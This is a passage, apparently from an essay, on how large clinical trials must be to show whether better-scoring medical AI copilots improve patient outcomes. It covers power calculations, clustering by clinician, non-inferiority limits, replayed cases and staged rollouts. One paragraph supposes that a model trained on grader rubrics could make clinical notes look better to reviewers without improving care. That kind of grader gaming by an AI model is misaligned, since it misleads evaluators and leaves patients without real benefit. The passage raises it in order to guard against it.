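In the Nairobi trial, treatment failed in about 2% of visits, so most patients would have been fine with any model. Suppose a better model lowers treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5%. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the number of patients needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

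where *p₁* is 0.020 and *p₂* is 0.015. The result is about 10,800 patients per group.

This is too few because patients who see the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. The intracluster correlation, *ρ*, measures how much of the variation in outcomes lies between clinicians. With *m* patients per clinician, the sample has to grow by a factor called the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

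The Nairobi trial had about 91 patients per clinician. If *ρ* is 0.01, the design effect is 1.9 and each group needs about 20,500 patients, so a two-group trial would need about 41,000 patients and 450 clinicians. The three-model trial would need about 61,500 patients and 675 clinicians, before any correction for multiple comparisons.

The intracluster correlation is an assumption. Agweyu and colleagues planned for a design effect of 1.5, which implies a correlation of about 0.006 and would lower the requirement to about 16,200 patients per group. A correlation of 0.02 would raise it to about 30,200. The size of the improvement matters much more:

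| Fall in treatment failure | Patients per group, ignoring clinicians | Patients per group, with *ρ* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 4,400 |
| 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 20,500 |
| 2.0% to 1.8% | 73,100 | 139,000 |

Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Two copilots probably differ less from each other than a copilot differs from no copilot, so expecting even a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% may be optimistic when comparing two models.

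Adding patients wouldn't be enough if the trial had too few clinicians. If outcomes among the same clinician's patients have a correlation of 0.01, those patients provide no more information than 100 independent patients, however many the clinician sees. A trial designed to detect a fall to 1.5% would therefore need at least 108 clinicians per group, about twice as many as in Nairobi.

The Nairobi researchers enrolled about 9,700 patients in 12 weeks. At that pace, enrolling 41,000 would take about a year and 61,500 about 18 months. A developer could replace the models several times in that period, so the trial would be more useful for testing whether rubric gains predict benefit than for choosing a current model to buy.

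Measuring an effect on deaths and hospital admissions would need still larger trials. For the Nairobi trial, two outside academics used simulations to estimate that adding these events as a main outcome would take more than 100,000 patients. The researchers decided not to extend the trial. A rough calculation supports the estimate: about 0.37% of patients without the copilot died or were admitted to hospital, so detecting a fall of a quarter would take about 60,000 patients per group, before adjusting for patients who share a clinician.

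### Cheaper evidence

**More common outcomes.** Researchers could ask expert reviewers whether each patient received an appropriate treatment plan. To detect a rise from 60% to 65% in the share of patients who did, they would need about 1,500 visits per group before accounting for correlation between visits to the same clinician. With 19 reviewed visits per clinician and an intracluster correlation of 0.05, they would need about 2,800 per group, about a seventh of the number needed for treatment failure.

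An appropriate plan is itself only a surrogate for patient outcomes. The Nairobi copilot also let clinicians copy its suggestions into their notes, so a model trained to score well with graders might make the notes look better to reviewers without changing the care much. Reviewers could reduce this problem by judging only the prescriptions, tests and referrals, with the model's explanations removed.

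Researchers could also study sicker patients. If treatment failed in 10% of them and a better model lowered this to 7.5%, each group would need about 3,800 patients after allowing for differences between clinicians. According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992), the heart drug researchers did something similar when they continued with a third drug, changing the rules to enrol patients who were more likely to have serious arrhythmias. A trial of sicker patients would miss needless referrals among people with mild illness, so researchers would have to count those separately.

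A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new treatment is worse than the old one by more than a limit that researchers set in advance. For example, they might accept a model only if the trial rules out more than two extra serious events per 1,000 patients. The entire 95% confidence interval has to lie below that limit, so finding no significant difference in a small trial isn't enough.

Suppose serious events happen in 0.4% of visits with either model. To rule out more than two extra events per 1,000 visits, a trial would need about 29,700 patients per group, after allowing for patients who share a clinician. But two extra events would be a 50% increase, which many patients would find unacceptable. Ruling out more than one would require almost 119,000 patients per group.

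The Nairobi trial set no such limit in advance. A smaller trial could set one for harmful advice that reaches the patient's record, since this is much more common than death. That would be a sensible early safeguard, but reviewers would have to agree on what counts as harmful, and Penda's two early audits suggest this isn't easy.

Agweyu and colleagues plan to release clinicians' anonymized notes, the copilot's answers and patient outcomes within 12 months of publication. Other researchers could then run several models on the same notes and have physicians judge which answers would have corrected a real mistake. Using the same cases for every model could make a few thousand visits enough to detect fairly small differences in the quality of advice.

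Replaying recorded cases with another model can't show what the clinician would have done with its advice. If the model recommends an oxygen reading that is missing from the record, nobody can go back and take it. The recorded outcomes followed the care that patients received, so they don't show whether the other model's plan would have worked better. Researchers could check whether patients fared better when clinicians happened to do what the high-scoring model recommends, but easy cases would distort that comparison too.

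The notes can also mislead, because clinicians with the copilot may have corrected them after reading its advice, leaving fewer mistakes for another model to find. Notes from the group without the copilot avoid this problem. Replays are best for choosing which models to put in a trial. If a model with a higher rubric score doesn't catch more real mistakes on stored notes, there is much less reason to expect it to help patients.

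**Staged rollouts.** Clinics have to upgrade their models eventually, and they could do so in random order, with a few switching each month until all had the new model. Researchers would compare clinics using the new and old models during the same weeks, so that a flu outbreak, for example, wouldn't skew the comparison. A network as large as Penda's could quickly collect data on many patients if it relied on routine records.

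Routine records miss patients who get worse and go to another hospital, which is why the Nairobi researchers phoned people. Penda's trial also involved only 16 clinics, so one unusual clinic can affect the result, and adding more visits doesn't fully solve this.

A major advantage of a rollout over a single trial is that each upgrade provides another pair of differences, one in rubric score and one in patient outcomes. Buyse and colleagues' analysis requires such pairs. A network that upgraded three times a year would have six pairs after two years, and a correlation would then have to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant. With ten pairs, it would have to exceed 0.63. Several networks could collect enough pairs sooner by sharing their results, though each difference in outcomes would need to be fairly precise.

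### Which results would count for or against prediction?

Before the trial, researchers should state how much benefit they expect from a given gain in score, because almost any result can look like a success afterwards. Suppose they predict that raising the rubric score from 0.45 to 0.60 will lower the treatment failure rate by half a percentage point. The table gives possible failure rates for a trial large enough to measure them precisely.

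| Untrained model, score 0.45 | Rubric-trained model, score 0.60 | Stronger model, score 0.60 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.5% | Supports prediction, because equal gains bring equal benefit |
| 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.5% | Weakens it, because the gain from training doesn't help |
| 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% | Weakens it, because training helps but the score doesn't explain why |
| 2.0% | 2.5% | 2.0% | Refutes it for this use, because a higher score brings no benefit or does harm |

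The result in the first row would be strong evidence, but it would come from only one group of clinics. To trust the score for new models, we would want to see the same pattern in other trials, with larger score gains bringing larger benefits. Serious harm would also have to stay within the limit set in advance, because the overall failure rate could fall even if serious harm rose.

If all three models had a failure rate of about 2.0%, a confidence interval that ruled out even a fall of 0.2 percentage points would be strong evidence against the prediction. An interval from a fall of 0.6 points to a rise of 0.6 would leave the question open. If treatment plans improved without a clear change in treatment failure, the result would support the link between the score and clinicians' decisions but leave the link to patient outcomes unproven.

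A clear failure in these clinics wouldn't settle whether rubric scores are useful for choosing a chatbot that people consult at home. For that, researchers would need to randomize members of the public to different models and find out who sought care, how quickly, and what happened to them.
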